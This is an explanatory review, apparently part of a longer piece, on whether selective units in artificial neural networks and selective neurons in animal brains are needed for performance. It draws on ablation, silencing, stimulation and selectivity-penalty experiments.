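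The way a network is trained also affects how concentrated the damage is, even when the task stays the same. Zhou and colleagues added dropout to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, so that half of its units were off at each training step. The worst losses from removing single units in that layer became much smaller, and far fewer of its units matched a human concept, but the worst losses grew in the layer before it. Batch normalization also reduced the worst losses, while overall accuracy stayed about the same.

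### Edges, grammar and sentiment

Studies of selectivity for features other than class have tended to find that selective units matter more. Ukita (2018) measured how strongly units in image classifiers prefer edges at a particular angle. Networks with more of this orientation selectivity generalized better. Ablating highly orientation-selective units in the early layers did more damage than ablating less selective ones, but ablation had little effect in deeper layers.

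This is consistent with damage being averaged over all classes. Nearly every photograph contains edges, so a unit for vertical edges can affect nearly every class, while a unit for monarch butterflies cannot. This difference also helps explain the negative correlation for class selectivity in early layers, where useful units are likely to be selective for simple patterns that many classes share.

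Results from language networks are mixed. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to predict linguistic properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the neurons of translation and language models, then ranked the neurons by their weight in the classifier. According to Amjad and colleagues, ablating the top-ranked neurons harmed the labelling of parts of speech and word meanings more than ablating the same number from the bottom. Some properties depended on a few neurons, and others were spread over many. *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?* (2019) reports a result for recurrent language networks that closely matches the result for the bed unit. Removing an arbitrary neuron hardly changed overall accuracy, but removing neurons that specialized in a particular label significantly reduced accuracy on that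 label.

The sentiment neuron of Radford and colleagues is the best-known counterexample. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, ran the test that the original study had left out and trained the sentiment classifier without that neuron. They used four sets of reviews and other short opinionated texts:

| Neurons available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
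|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

Removing the sentiment neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 points, and on one data set accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 neurons, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron alone. Only about one in 40 of these sets would have included the sentiment neuron, so it can't explain their success. Although the sentiment neuron alone does nearly as well as all 4,096 neurons, these results refute the suggestion that it holds almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

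The experiment tests whether other neurons carry the same information, not whether the language model depends on the neuron. The classifier learned new weights after each removal, so it could adjust to the loss, which an ablated network cannot do. The neuron also kept working inside the language model while the model processed the review. Because the model is recurrent, some of the other neurons may have received their information about sentiment from the neuron withheld from the classifier. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that fixing the neuron's value changes the tone of the model's text.

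### Selective and active

If selectivity alone is a poor guide to damage, also considering how active a unit is may help. The class selectivity index divides by total activity, so it doesn't reflect activity level. A unit that averages 0.02 for one class and 0 for the rest has an index of 1, while a unit that averages 6 for one class and 2 for the rest has an index of only 0.5. For those preferred classes, setting the first unit to zero removes an average signal of 0.02 from the next layer's input, compared with 6 for the second. The first could do as much damage only if its outgoing weights were about 300 times as large.

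Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested activity and selectivity together in AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, all trained on ImageNet. Their method had four steps:

1. For a class such as "bookcase", average each unit's activation over pictures of that class and over pictures of other classes.
2. Take the difference between the two averages as the unit's selectivity for the class, and its overall activity as its magnitude.
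3. Divide each layer's units into four bands by selectivity and each band into four groups by magnitude, which gives 16 groups of equal size.
4. Ablate one group at a time and count how many places the correct class falls in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes.

Removing the group highest in both selectivity and magnitude did the most damage in all four networks. In AlexNet and VGG16, it usually did far more damage than removing neighbouring groups. In one layer of AlexNet, it pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places. For "junco", a small bird, removing a group never caused a drop of more than 60 places in any layer. In MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, other groups mattered too.

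Hayne and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies found so little. Ranking units by selectivity alone groups the few that matter with many quiet ones that don't, so the average effect of removing them is weak. They also trained a linear classifier on each group of units to recognize the class. The groups it did best on included units that were highly selective for the class and units that responded to nearly everything except the class. Removing the second kind did not affect the network's ability to recognize the class, even though the classifier could recognize it from them.

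Part of the result may be an artifact of zero ablation, because zero is an especially unusual value for units that are normally very active. Setting the same groups of units to their average activation instead would help to test this.

### What ablation cannot settle about selectivity

If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one class more than removing random directions does, that is good evidence that the trained network uses the unit to recognize that class. Accuracy may fail to drop only because another unit duplicates the one removed.

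Even when removing a selective unit clearly damages the network, this does not show that the unit's selectivity is the reason. Ablation removes everything about the unit, including the strength of its activity and its connections to the next layer. Comparing units that differ in selectivity does not fully solve the problem, because they also tend to differ in depth, activity and number of copies. The results of Amjad and colleagues and of Hayne and colleagues show how much these other differences can change the answer.

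Leavitt and Morcos raise a more basic limitation, which is that ablation only tests a network that was trained with the unit present. It cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units at all, or whether it would have done better with fewer of them. A network can depend heavily on a unit that it could easily have learned to do without.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that a damaged network regained most of its original accuracy after one more pass through the training data, regardless of where the damage was or how severe. Removing units can therefore hurt a trained network's performance even when the network can relearn the task without them. To test whether selectivity itself helps or harms a network, researchers have to change selectivity during training, as Leavitt and Morcos later did.

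## What happens when selective brain cells are silenced or stimulated?

In the brain too, a cell's tuning, meaning the stimuli or actions it responds to, does not show whether the animal needs the cell. To find out, researchers silence cells or make them fire, and watch what the animal does. Most of these interventions affect from a dozen to hundreds of thousands of neurons, so they test groups of cells rather than single cells.

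### Silencing a decision area

The best-known evidence against relying on tuning comes from two areas of the monkey brain. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) each respond to motion in a particular direction. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) gradually raise or lower their firing while a monkey decides which way something is moving, and they do so faster when the motion is stronger. This led to a model in which LIP adds up the evidence for a decision, or at least reflects the running total.

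*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) tested the model by silencing each area separately. Two monkeys watched about a second of motion and then reported its direction by looking at one of two targets. The researchers first measured each neuron's choice probability, which is how well its firing predicts the monkey's choice when the motion stays the same. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect prediction.

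They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons but not the fibres passing between them, at the sites where they had found the most neurons with typical tuning. Recordings a millimetre away showed that the neurons there had stopped firing. The team estimated that the drug silenced neurons within about 2.5 millimetres of each injection site. Monkey cortex has tens of thousands of neurons per cubic millimetre, so each injection probably silenced at least several hundred thousand.

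| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the area silenced | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

Silencing MT removed about two-thirds of the monkeys' sensitivity, meaning how steeply their choices depended on the strength of the motion. The monkeys did well again when the team moved the motion to a part of the screen that intact MT neurons covered, so drowsiness did not explain the loss. Silencing LIP had no measurable effect on sensitivity and did not bias the monkeys towards either target, even though LIP neurons predicted their choices much better than MT neurons did.

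The LIP injections did affect behaviour in another task. When the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the side opposite the injection about 9% less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate.

The monkeys needed their MT neurons, which are also tuned, so these results do not mean that tuned cells are dispensable. Tuning to the monkey's own choice, however, failed to predict importance. A neuron's firing may predict a choice because the neuron helps to make it, or because the areas making the choice send signals about it to the neuron. Katz and colleagues suggest that LIP's signals could come from such feedback or be a by-product of long training.

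*Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these possibilities. The researchers measured how well slow electrical signals in the visual areas MT and V4 predicted monkeys' choices, before and after silencing the local neurons. A signal that remains after the silencing probably comes from elsewhere. They found that signals from different sources appear in different frequency bands.

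### Recovery within a few hundred trials

Other areas might also take over when LIP is silent. Katz and colleagues looked for this and found no sign that performance changed during a session or between sessions. In six more sessions, they put both targets on the side that the silenced LIP normally covers, so the LIP in the other hemisphere could help less. The monkeys' decisions still did not clearly change.

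Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) did find compensation after silencing more of the area, in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*. They first mapped where the relevant neurons were in each of four monkeys, then silenced about 1.5 times the volume that Katz and colleagues had. Three monkeys received several injections of muscimol. In the fourth, the team used a virus to give neurons a receptor that silences them when the animal receives a particular drug. Two monkeys judged the direction of motion, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

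In the first 100 trials after the silencing, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often than before. In sessions with a clear bias at the start, they were right about 60% of the time when the correct target was on the affected side, and 80% to 100% of the time when it was on the other. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by 500, although the neurons remained silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias also weakened from session to session. Two monkeys tested at the end of a session still strongly preferred treats on the unaffected side, so they had recovered only in the task they had practised.

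Recovery can be even faster. Jeurissen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers suppressed monkeys' MT neurons with optogenetics, a technique that makes neurons sensitive to light, and the monkeys compensated within a single trial.

The 2016 result therefore does not establish that LIP plays no part in decisions. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier injections missed many of the relevant neurons, and that those at the edge of the silenced region took over quickly. That could explain why Katz and colleagues saw no gradual recovery, but nobody observed this takeover in their monkeys. Both studies found that silencing LIP did not consistently change the monkeys' sensitivity. Even the larger inactivation mainly biased their choices. A brain cannot always compensate so well, since silencing MT with muscimol reduced sensitivity by two-thirds, averaged over whole sessions.

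Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that "causation does not imply necessity", meaning that an ability can survive the silencing of cells that normally contribute to it. They also warn that silencing one area can disrupt healthy areas that depend on its signals, so losing an ability does not prove that the silenced cells produced it. Both problems apply to artificial networks too, but a brain can learn to use its remaining cells differently, while a network with fixed weights can only fall back on copies it already has.

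### Stimulating face cells

Stimulation avoids part of the compensation problem, since a backup can replace a missing signal but does not automatically cancel an added one. Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006), in *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, used it on the inferior temporal cortex, where Gross's laboratory had found face-selective neurons. Two monkeys saw noisy pictures for 54 milliseconds each and judged whether they showed a face. At each recording site, the team measured how well the combined activity of the nearby neurons separated faces from other things:

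d′ = (mean response to faces − mean response to other images) / √(average of the two variances)

They called a site face-selective if its d′ was above 1, and tested 31 such sites and 55 others. On some trials they passed a weak current through the electrode for 50 milliseconds.

At 19 of the 31 face-selective sites, the current made the monkeys choose "face" significantly more often. It did so at only one of the other 55 sites, and that site had a d′ of 0.94, just below the cutoff. The current did not significantly shift choices towards "not a face" at any site. The shift towards "face" was larger at more selective sites, with a correlation of 0.64 when the current came 50 to 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, which is when signals about faces first reach the area. The correlation was only 0.15 and not significant when the current came earlier.

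Morcos and colleagues looked for a similar relationship between selectivity and importance in image classifiers and did not find it. But stimulation only measures what cells can make a monkey do, so silencing is needed to measure what the monkey loses without them. In *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior* (2017), monkeys became worse at detecting faces when muscimol silenced one of 12 face-selective areas.

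Both experiments stimulated groups of neurons rather than single cells, since each pulse of current excites many neurons, and the method doesn't show how many. Stimulation worked for Afraz and colleagues because face-selective neurons cluster together, and the effect was much larger where the neighbouring sites were also face-selective. If the same neurons had been scattered among others with different tuning, the current would have activated a mixture of face-selective and other neurons.

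The tuning of these clusters also does not fully predict what they can affect. *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects* (2017) reports that stimulating face-selective areas in monkeys strongly distorted how they saw faces. Stimulation did not change how they saw many other objects, but it did change how they saw apples, cartoon houses and even some objects that had not activated the area at all.

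### Driving chosen place cells

Optogenetics lets researchers select individual neurons by their tuning, even when neighbouring neurons are tuned differently. *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (Robinson, Descamps and colleagues, 2020) used it on place cells, which are scattered through the hippocampus. Mice ran along a two-metre virtual track and had to stop and lick in a reward zone to get sugar water. The trial failed if they licked more than ten times elsewhere.

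For the first 15 minutes of a session, the team recorded about 600 neurons, of which about 140 were place cells. They then used light to activate one group of cells for one second whenever the mouse passed a point in the middle of the track. In some sessions they targeted about 49 place cells that normally fired in the reward zone, and in others about 44 that normally fired near the start. On average, about 14 of the targeted cells responded reliably.

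Activating the reward-zone cells made the mice lick more at the stimulation point, before they reached the reward zone. Activating the start-zone cells did not increase licking there, but the mice ran past the reward zone more often than when the reward-zone cells were activated, as if they were at an earlier point on the track. Activating cells that were not place cells did not increase licking, even though more cells responded in those sessions.

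These controls make the experiment unusually good evidence that tuning can predict a cell's influence. The technique and brain region were the same in every session, and only the tuning of the targeted cells differed. The number of responding reward-zone cells accounted for about a third of the variation in how much licking increased, while the total number of stimulated cells, whatever their tuning, accounted for less than 2%. The one-third figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 reward-zone sessions. The light also probably activated some neurons above or below the recorded layer. Such off-target activation was still a problem in 2026, when *Computational optimization of two-photon holographic stimulation sites in vivo* introduced a way to reduce it by measuring how each neuron reacts to light aimed nearby and adjusting the aim.

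Whether an animal needs dorsal CA1, a part of the hippocampus with many place cells, depends on how it solves the task. *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* (2026) used light to silence as much of this region as possible. The animals needed activity there when they had to navigate by the layout of their surroundings, but not when they could navigate by directions relative to their own bodies. The light silenced cells regardless of their tuning, so the experiment cannot separate the contribution of place cells from that of their neighbours.

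### What a rat can report about one cell

Rats can sometimes detect activity in a single cortical neuron. In a 2008 experiment, researchers trained rats to respond when a weak current stimulated the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. They then placed an electrode beside one neuron and made it fire a short burst. The rats responded more often than on trials without stimulation, though the burst produced a response in only about 5% of trials on average. The effects were weak when the stimulated cell was probably excitatory, and stronger and more variable when it was probably inhibitory.

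A neuron's tuning partly predicts its effect on behavior. In *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, Borst and Houweling (2018) found that an excitatory neuron's effect on detection was related to how strongly it fired when something touched the whiskers.

A 5% effect is small, but the intervention involved only one cell. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* (2020) found that mice began to detect stimulation when it activated about 14 cortical neurons, and that their performance levelled off at about 37. The threshold was the point at which the fitted curve had risen 10% of the way up, so a weaker effect from a single cell is not surprising.

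The experiments show that one cell can influence behaviour, but they are not evidence for grandmother cells. The rats reported only that something had happened, not what it was, so nobody knows whether the cell represented anything in particular. One cell's burst also spreads to the cells it connects to. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* (2021) reproduces the surprising finding that a rat's chance of responding depends heavily on whether the current driving the cell is regular or irregular, and very little on how strong the current is or how long it lasts. The model includes the surrounding network and a separate detector that reads its activity, so its explanation of this single-cell effect still involves a population.

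### Choosing cells during behaviour

Stimulating cells with the same tuning does not always have the same effect. *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers activated groups of similarly tuned neurons in the visual cortex of 12 mice as they tried to detect visual patterns. The stimulation helped the mice detect very faint patterns (2% contrast) but made them worse at detecting patterns with 10% contrast. Both effects appeared only when the mice were more engaged in the task. If researchers had tested only one contrast, they could have concluded that these neurons simply help detection or simply interfere with it.

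Some newer methods select both which cells to stimulate and when. *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior* (2025) presents a system that identifies texture-selective neurons while an animal tells textures apart, and stimulates them according to their preferred texture and the one present in that trial. The system is meant to respond to ongoing activity because the effects of a fixed intervention can fade over trials or reverse when the animal's state changes.

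Electrodes can also target cells by their tuning, though less precisely than light. In *Modulation of place cells using targeted stimulation with bidirectional microelectrode arrays* (2026), researchers found place cells by recording their activity and then stimulated them through the same electrode array. The mice learned a spatial task faster. But place cells form only small clusters, so the current may well have reached other kinds of cells.

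*Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* (2026) tested how tuned cells affect other brain areas, rather than behaviour. The researchers used light to activate mouse visual neurons that preferred the same orientation, while recording from the surrounding areas. A decoder trained to identify the orientation of real striped patterns from the brain's responses could also classify the activity produced by stimulating the neurons while the screen was blank. This is evidence that the neurons pass on information that matches their tuning, but it does not establish that the mice saw stripes.

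### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Nobody knows for certain what any of these brain cells are for, so it is hard to tell when silencing or recording them has given the wrong answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by using neuroscientists' methods on a system that engineers understand completely. In a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from the Apple I and the Commodore 64, they removed the 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked after each removal whether the processor could still start three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

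Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. The transistors are parts of simple circuits, such as those that add numbers, and none is specialized for a game. But the usual logic of lesion studies would imply that a transistor is specialized for *Donkey Kong* if removing it stops only that game.

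An adding circuit could seem to belong to one game if, for example, only *Donkey Kong* had to carry a digit from the fourth place to the fifth while starting up. Removing a transistor that handles this carry would then stop *Donkey Kong* but not the other two games. A researcher who labelled it a *Donkey Kong* transistor would not expect its removal to stop a fourth game that needed the same carry, but it would. Zhou and colleagues could likewise have mistaken the bed unit in their image classifier for a youth hostel unit if they had not also looked at what activated it.

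However, tuning was misleading in the microprocessor too. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike and compared the spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, although none of the five they show has a direct role in setting it. This is probably because the transistors' activity and the picture both change from one stage of the game to the next.

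Studying the whole population did not solve the problem. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns with non-negative matrix factorization, the method that Colin and colleagues later used to find directions in image networks. Some of the patterns closely followed signals in the processor, such as its clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but this explained very little about how the processor computes.

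A processor differs from a brain in ways that limit the comparison. Removing one transistor from this chip has a 44% chance of stopping every game, while a brain loses single neurons without obvious harm. The chip also cannot reorganize itself after damage, and Jonas and Kording acknowledge that studying tuning may be more justified in brains because brain areas are more strongly modular. Their results are a reason for caution when inferring a part's function from one lesion or one tuning curve, but they do not prove that these methods always fail.

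They think the lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation, because a failure would then have pointed to the circuit for that operation. Equally simple tasks for animals are very hard to find. Even to report which way some dots are moving, a monkey must pay attention, remember what the two targets mean and move its eyes.

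## Do networks need selective units, and can selectivity harm them?

Researchers can test whether an artificial network has to develop selective units by training it again with a single change, a rule that discourages its units from becoming selective. Ablating units or silencing brain cells cannot show whether a system had to develop selective parts. Leavitt and Morcos retrained image classifiers in this way in 2020 and found that they did not need most of their class selectivity. Reducing selectivity made some of the classifiers more accurate, and increasing it made all of them less accurate.

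### A penalty on selectivity

A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Leavitt and Morcos added a second term to the loss:

loss = classification error − α × (mean class selectivity index)

The classification error is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Training can act on the index defined in the first section because one can calculate how a small change to any weight affects it. If α is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so training reduces selectivity. A positive α makes training increase it, and setting α to zero gives ordinary training.

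Suppose α is −1 and a network's mean selectivity falls from 0.35 to 0.22. The second term falls by 0.13, so the change reduces the loss as long as the classification error rises by less than 0.13. The error would rise by that much if the probability of the correct class dropped by about 12%, for example from 0.50 to 0.44.

Leavitt and Morcos averaged the index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, because later layers have more units and would otherwise dominate the average. They left out the output layer, where each unit stands for a class and has to be selective. They trained ResNet18 and ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. They trained 20 copies of the network for each setting, from different random starting points.

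### Accuracy with less selectivity and with more

The table shows the results for ResNet18. The third column restates the index as a unit's average response to the other classes, given as a share of its response to the class that activates it most.

| α | Mean selectivity | Response to other classes | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 48% | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 64% | 53.60% |
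| −3 | 0.12 | 79% | no different from α = 0 |
| beyond −3.5 | below 0.10 | above 82% | increasingly worse than at α = 0 |

Lowering selectivity raised ResNet50's accuracy by about one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it didn't improve accuracy but did little harm. Cutting ResNet20's selectivity by 60% (2.5-fold) had no effect on accuracy, and a 20-fold cut lowered accuracy by about two points. VGG16's accuracy fell by half a point with a fivefold cut and by about one point with a tenfold cut.

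Promoting selectivity reduced accuracy in every network. In ResNet18, the drop was already significant at α = 0.1, the weakest setting tested, and accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5. When α had a magnitude of 2, networks trained to reduce selectivity were six points more accurate than networks trained to increase it.

Leavitt and Morcos tested several ways the pressure to be selective could have done this damage other than through selectivity itself. Some units in ResNet20 "died", meaning that their rectifiers gave zero for every picture, which also stops a unit from learning. With a modified rectifier that lets part of each negative sum through, no units died, but accuracy still collapsed. A unit can also reach an index of 1 by responding to only a few pictures of one class, but at α = 0.7, when ResNet20 had already lost five points, most of its units still responded to more than 80% of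 pictures. They also considered whether the pressure locked units into the class they preferred at the start. Nearly all units changed their preferred class at least once during training, and introducing the pressure gradually made little difference.

The effect also depended on depth. When Leavitt and Morcos lowered selectivity only in the first three layers, ResNet18 improved and ResNet20 hardly changed. When they lowered it only in the last three, ResNet18 gained less than half a point of accuracy, and only under a mild penalty, while ResNet20 became less accurate. Class selectivity therefore seems more useful near the output, where the network has to choose a class. Even there, increasing it reduced accuracy immediately.

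### Did the selectivity move to other directions?

A network might satisfy the penalty without losing any selectivity. The penalty applies only to individual units, so training could rotate the class-selective directions away from the unit axes. Each unit would then look unselective, but a weighted combination of units would still pick out a class.

In one check, Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalty had only rotated the selectivity from single units into combinations of units. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of units in one network that correlate best with combinations in another. Rotating a layer's axes does not change the result. Networks trained with the same penalty differ by chance, so they first measured the distance between every pair of 20 such networks. They then measured the distances from these networks to 20 ordinary ones. A rotation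 alone should have left the two sets of distances similar. The distances to the ordinary networks were larger at every penalty strength except the weakest one in ResNet18, and they grew with the penalty.

This shows that the penalty did more than rotate the representation, but not that it removed selectivity. To measure selectivity directly, Leavitt and Morcos used an optimizer to search each layer for the set of perpendicular axes with the highest mean selectivity. They chose the axes using one set of pictures and scored them on another. The best axes were always more selective than the units, but their selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty reduced selectivity along other directions too.

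In the last two convolutional layers, however, the selectivity that the optimizer could recover barely changed with the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that closeness to the output may protect this selectivity. This makes sense, because the output layer calculates each class's score as a weighted sum of the activity just before it. An accurate network therefore needs a useful direction for every class there, however unselective its units are. In these two layers, the penalty may have mostly moved selectivity off the units' axes.

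The search could also have missed selective directions in the other layers. It considered only as many axes as the layer has units, all at right angles, whereas a network that stores features in superposition uses more directions than it has units, and they overlap. It also averaged over all the axes, so many unselective directions could have hidden a few very selective ones. The search makes a simple rotation unlikely in the early and middle layers, but some class-selective directions may remain there.

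### From "can be reduced" to "does not matter"

Leavitt and Morcos accept that a network trained with the penalty may learn a different solution from one trained without it. Suppose an ordinary network relies on a bed unit to recognize bedrooms, while a penalized network recognizes them from a pattern over 50 units. The penalized network shows that the task does not require a bed unit. But an explanation of the ordinary network still has to mention the bed unit, because that network uses it.

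The penalty also affects some kinds of feature much more than others. A unit for vertical edges scores close to zero if all the classes have about as many edges, so the penalty has almost no effect on it. If half of 200 classes are furry, a unit that responds equally to all of those and to nothing else scores 0.34. A unit for a part found in only ten classes scores 0.91 and is penalized much more. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether networks need selectivity for simple patterns that many classes share, which is the kind Ukita found to be useful.

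Even for class selectivity, the results are about averages across units. A mean of 0.22 could come from every unit scoring 0.22, or from a tenth of the units scoring 1 and the rest about 0.13. A network could therefore keep a few very selective units under a moderate penalty. This is less plausible at the extreme settings, where mean selectivity in ResNet20 fell to a few thousandths.

The index can also fall even if a unit still separates the classes equally well. Suppose a unit averages 1 for its favourite class and 0 for the others, which gives an index of 1. If the network adds 9 to the unit's activity for every picture, the averages become 10 and 9 and the index falls to 0.05, but the next layer can subtract the constant. Two results make it unlikely that the networks lowered the index this way. The penalty also lowered the units' precision, which adding a constant doesn't affect because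 it depends only on which pictures activate a unit most. Leavitt and Morcos also got similar results when they penalized d′, the measure that Afraz and colleagues used for face cells, and adding a constant doesn't change d′ either.

The claim that ordinary levels of selectivity can be harmful has less support than the claim that networks need little of it. The evidence comes from ResNet18 and ResNet50 trained on Tiny ImageNet, and no network improved on CIFAR-10. Many penalties improve accuracy on new pictures by making it harder for a network to memorize its training pictures. Some of the two-point gain may have come from this effect rather than from reduced selectivity itself. Comparing the selectivity penalty with equally strong penalties on unrelated properties would help separate the two explanations.

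None of the experiments tested whether people could understand the units, although Synced (2020), an AI news site, described the work as addressing whether "easy-to-interpret neurons are actually necessary". A unit that detects fur is easy to interpret even with a selectivity index of 0.34, about the average for an ordinary ResNet18. Gale and colleagues found that units in AlexNet with much higher indices can be hard to describe.

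### The first epoch of training

If networks don't need class-selective units, it is odd that training keeps producing them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), including Leavitt and Morcos, looked for the reason in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They followed ResNet50 as it learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet over 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. Almost all earlier studies had either examined units only after training or applied the same pressure on selectivity throughout training.

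In ResNet50, which has four modules of stacked layers, class selectivity rose sharply in every module during the first epoch of training. In the first three modules it fell within a few epochs and settled at a lower level, while in the last it stayed high. Ranadive and colleagues therefore describe the class-selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network as a vestige of early training.

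They tested whether the network uses these units by removing units from most to least selective and comparing the damage with that from removing units in random order. In the first and third modules, removing selective units did more damage in the early epochs than later, while the damage from random removal hardly changed. The second module showed this pattern less clearly. At every stage, though, random removal did more damage in these three modules than removing the most selective units first. The last module was the only one where selective units ever mattered more than a typical unit.

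The stronger evidence comes from changing selectivity at different times in training. Ranadive and colleagues applied the penalty to the first three modules with α at −20. Networks penalized from the start learned much less well, but those penalized only from the sixth epoch did almost as well as ordinary networks. Later experiments gave the same result when the penalty began as early as the second epoch.

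They also continued training for 60 epochs. The network penalized from the start never caught up with the one penalized from the sixth epoch, even though both faced the same penalty for 55 of the 60 epochs. This is good evidence that something in the first epoch affects which solution the network can reach later. But when they switched the penalty off after four epochs, the network recovered its lost accuracy by about epoch 20. Early suppression therefore delays learning but does no permanent damage, provided it stops.

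The harm also depends on how strong the penalty is. Penalizing selectivity from the start made little difference at α = −1, the setting at which ResNet18 had done best in 2020. The harm appeared at −5 and was severe at −10 and −20. A network that guesses equally among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of ln 1,000, or 6.9. With α at −20, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 7 to the loss. At the start of training, making units unselective can therefore reduce the loss about as much as learning to classify can. The easiest way to make a unit unselective is to make it respond the same way to every input, which would also destroy useful information. The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of low selectivity from the effect of losing this information.

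Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selectivity early in training is a shortcut. In a ResNet, connections that skip over layers carry signals almost directly from the early layers to the late ones. The team compared how layers represented the same pictures and found that early and late layers were very similar at first, then diverged as training continued. A new network may therefore behave almost like a single layer, so that a rough class detector anywhere in it can contribute directly to the output. Those detectors lose much of their value once the layers specialize. The similarity between layers fits this account but does not prove it, since nobody blocked the skip connections to see whether the early rise in selectivity disappeared.

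In two smaller networks, ResNet18 and ResNet34, the early rise in selectivity occurred only in the last two modules. Strongly penalizing selectivity from the start harmed both networks, so the main result does not depend on ResNet50's size. Increasing selectivity in the first few epochs also harmed ResNet50. The team concluded that a network learns roughly the right amount of selectivity by itself, whereas the 2020 results suggested that ResNet18 learned too much. Differences in data, networks or penalties could explain the disagreement.

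All these networks are convolutional image classifiers. Ranadive and colleagues warn that networks trained on language may behave differently.

### Corrupted pictures and deliberate attacks

Accuracy on clean photographs is only one measure of whether selectivity is harmful. Leavitt and Morcos followed up their experiment with *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), which used altered pictures to test networks trained with the same kind of penalty. Some pictures had ordinary corruptions, such as noise or blur, and others had adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations calculated to make the network fail.

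Networks with lower selectivity were more robust to the corrupted pictures, but networks with higher selectivity were more robust to adversarial changes. Making a network more robust also changes how selective its units become. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), an earlier paper by the pair, had the same main findings.

The explanation involves dimensionality, the number of independent ways a layer's activity varies. Less selective networks had higher dimensionality in their early layers, and adversarial changes increased it more than ordinary corruptions did. Units in less selective networks also reacted more consistently to small changes in the input. An attacker who can choose the changes then has more units to exploit at once, while random noise is unlikely to push them all in a harmful direction.

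These results make it misleading to call selectivity simply harmful. An engineer worried about blurred photographs might want less of it, while one worried about attacks might want more. Neither preference depends on whether the units are easy to explain.

### Making claims about neurons testable

Leavitt and Morcos argued more broadly in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, also from 2020, that researchers who explain neural networks rely too much on intuition and striking pictures, and too rarely state what result would prove them wrong.

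A picture of a neuron's ideal input can mislead, as one of their examples shows. The neuron in the example responds to random static, in which every pixel varies independently around grey. An optimizer that searches for the neuron's ideal picture may produce a plain grey square, because that is the single most likely picture, even though real static almost never looks like that. With 1,000 pixels, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical picture is about 32 units away from plain grey, and hardly any are closer than 29. People expect most pictures to be near plain grey because a bell curve in one dimension is concentrated around its centre.

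The other main example in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* is the saliency map, a coloured overlay that is supposed to show which parts of a picture influenced a network's decision. It describes experiments by Adebayo and others in which many saliency methods produced nearly the same map after the experimenters replaced the network's weights with random ones. Those maps could not have been explaining what the network had learned. They looked convincing because they highlighted edges, which people also find important.

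The paper then improves a claim about neurons in four steps:

| Claim | What is wrong with it, or better about it |
|---|---|
| Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks work | No result could refute it |
| If feature selectivity is important, feature-selective neurons will exist | They could exist without being important |
| If feature selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons will lower accuracy | It predicts the result of an intervention |
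| Ablating curve neurons will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity, but if directions matter more, ablating a curve direction will lower it further | It predicts where the damage will be and compares two explanations |

The last claim avoids a weakness of the 2018 ablation experiments, which mostly measured damage averaged over all classes. It also applies the same test to neurons and directions, which few of the papers on either side had done.

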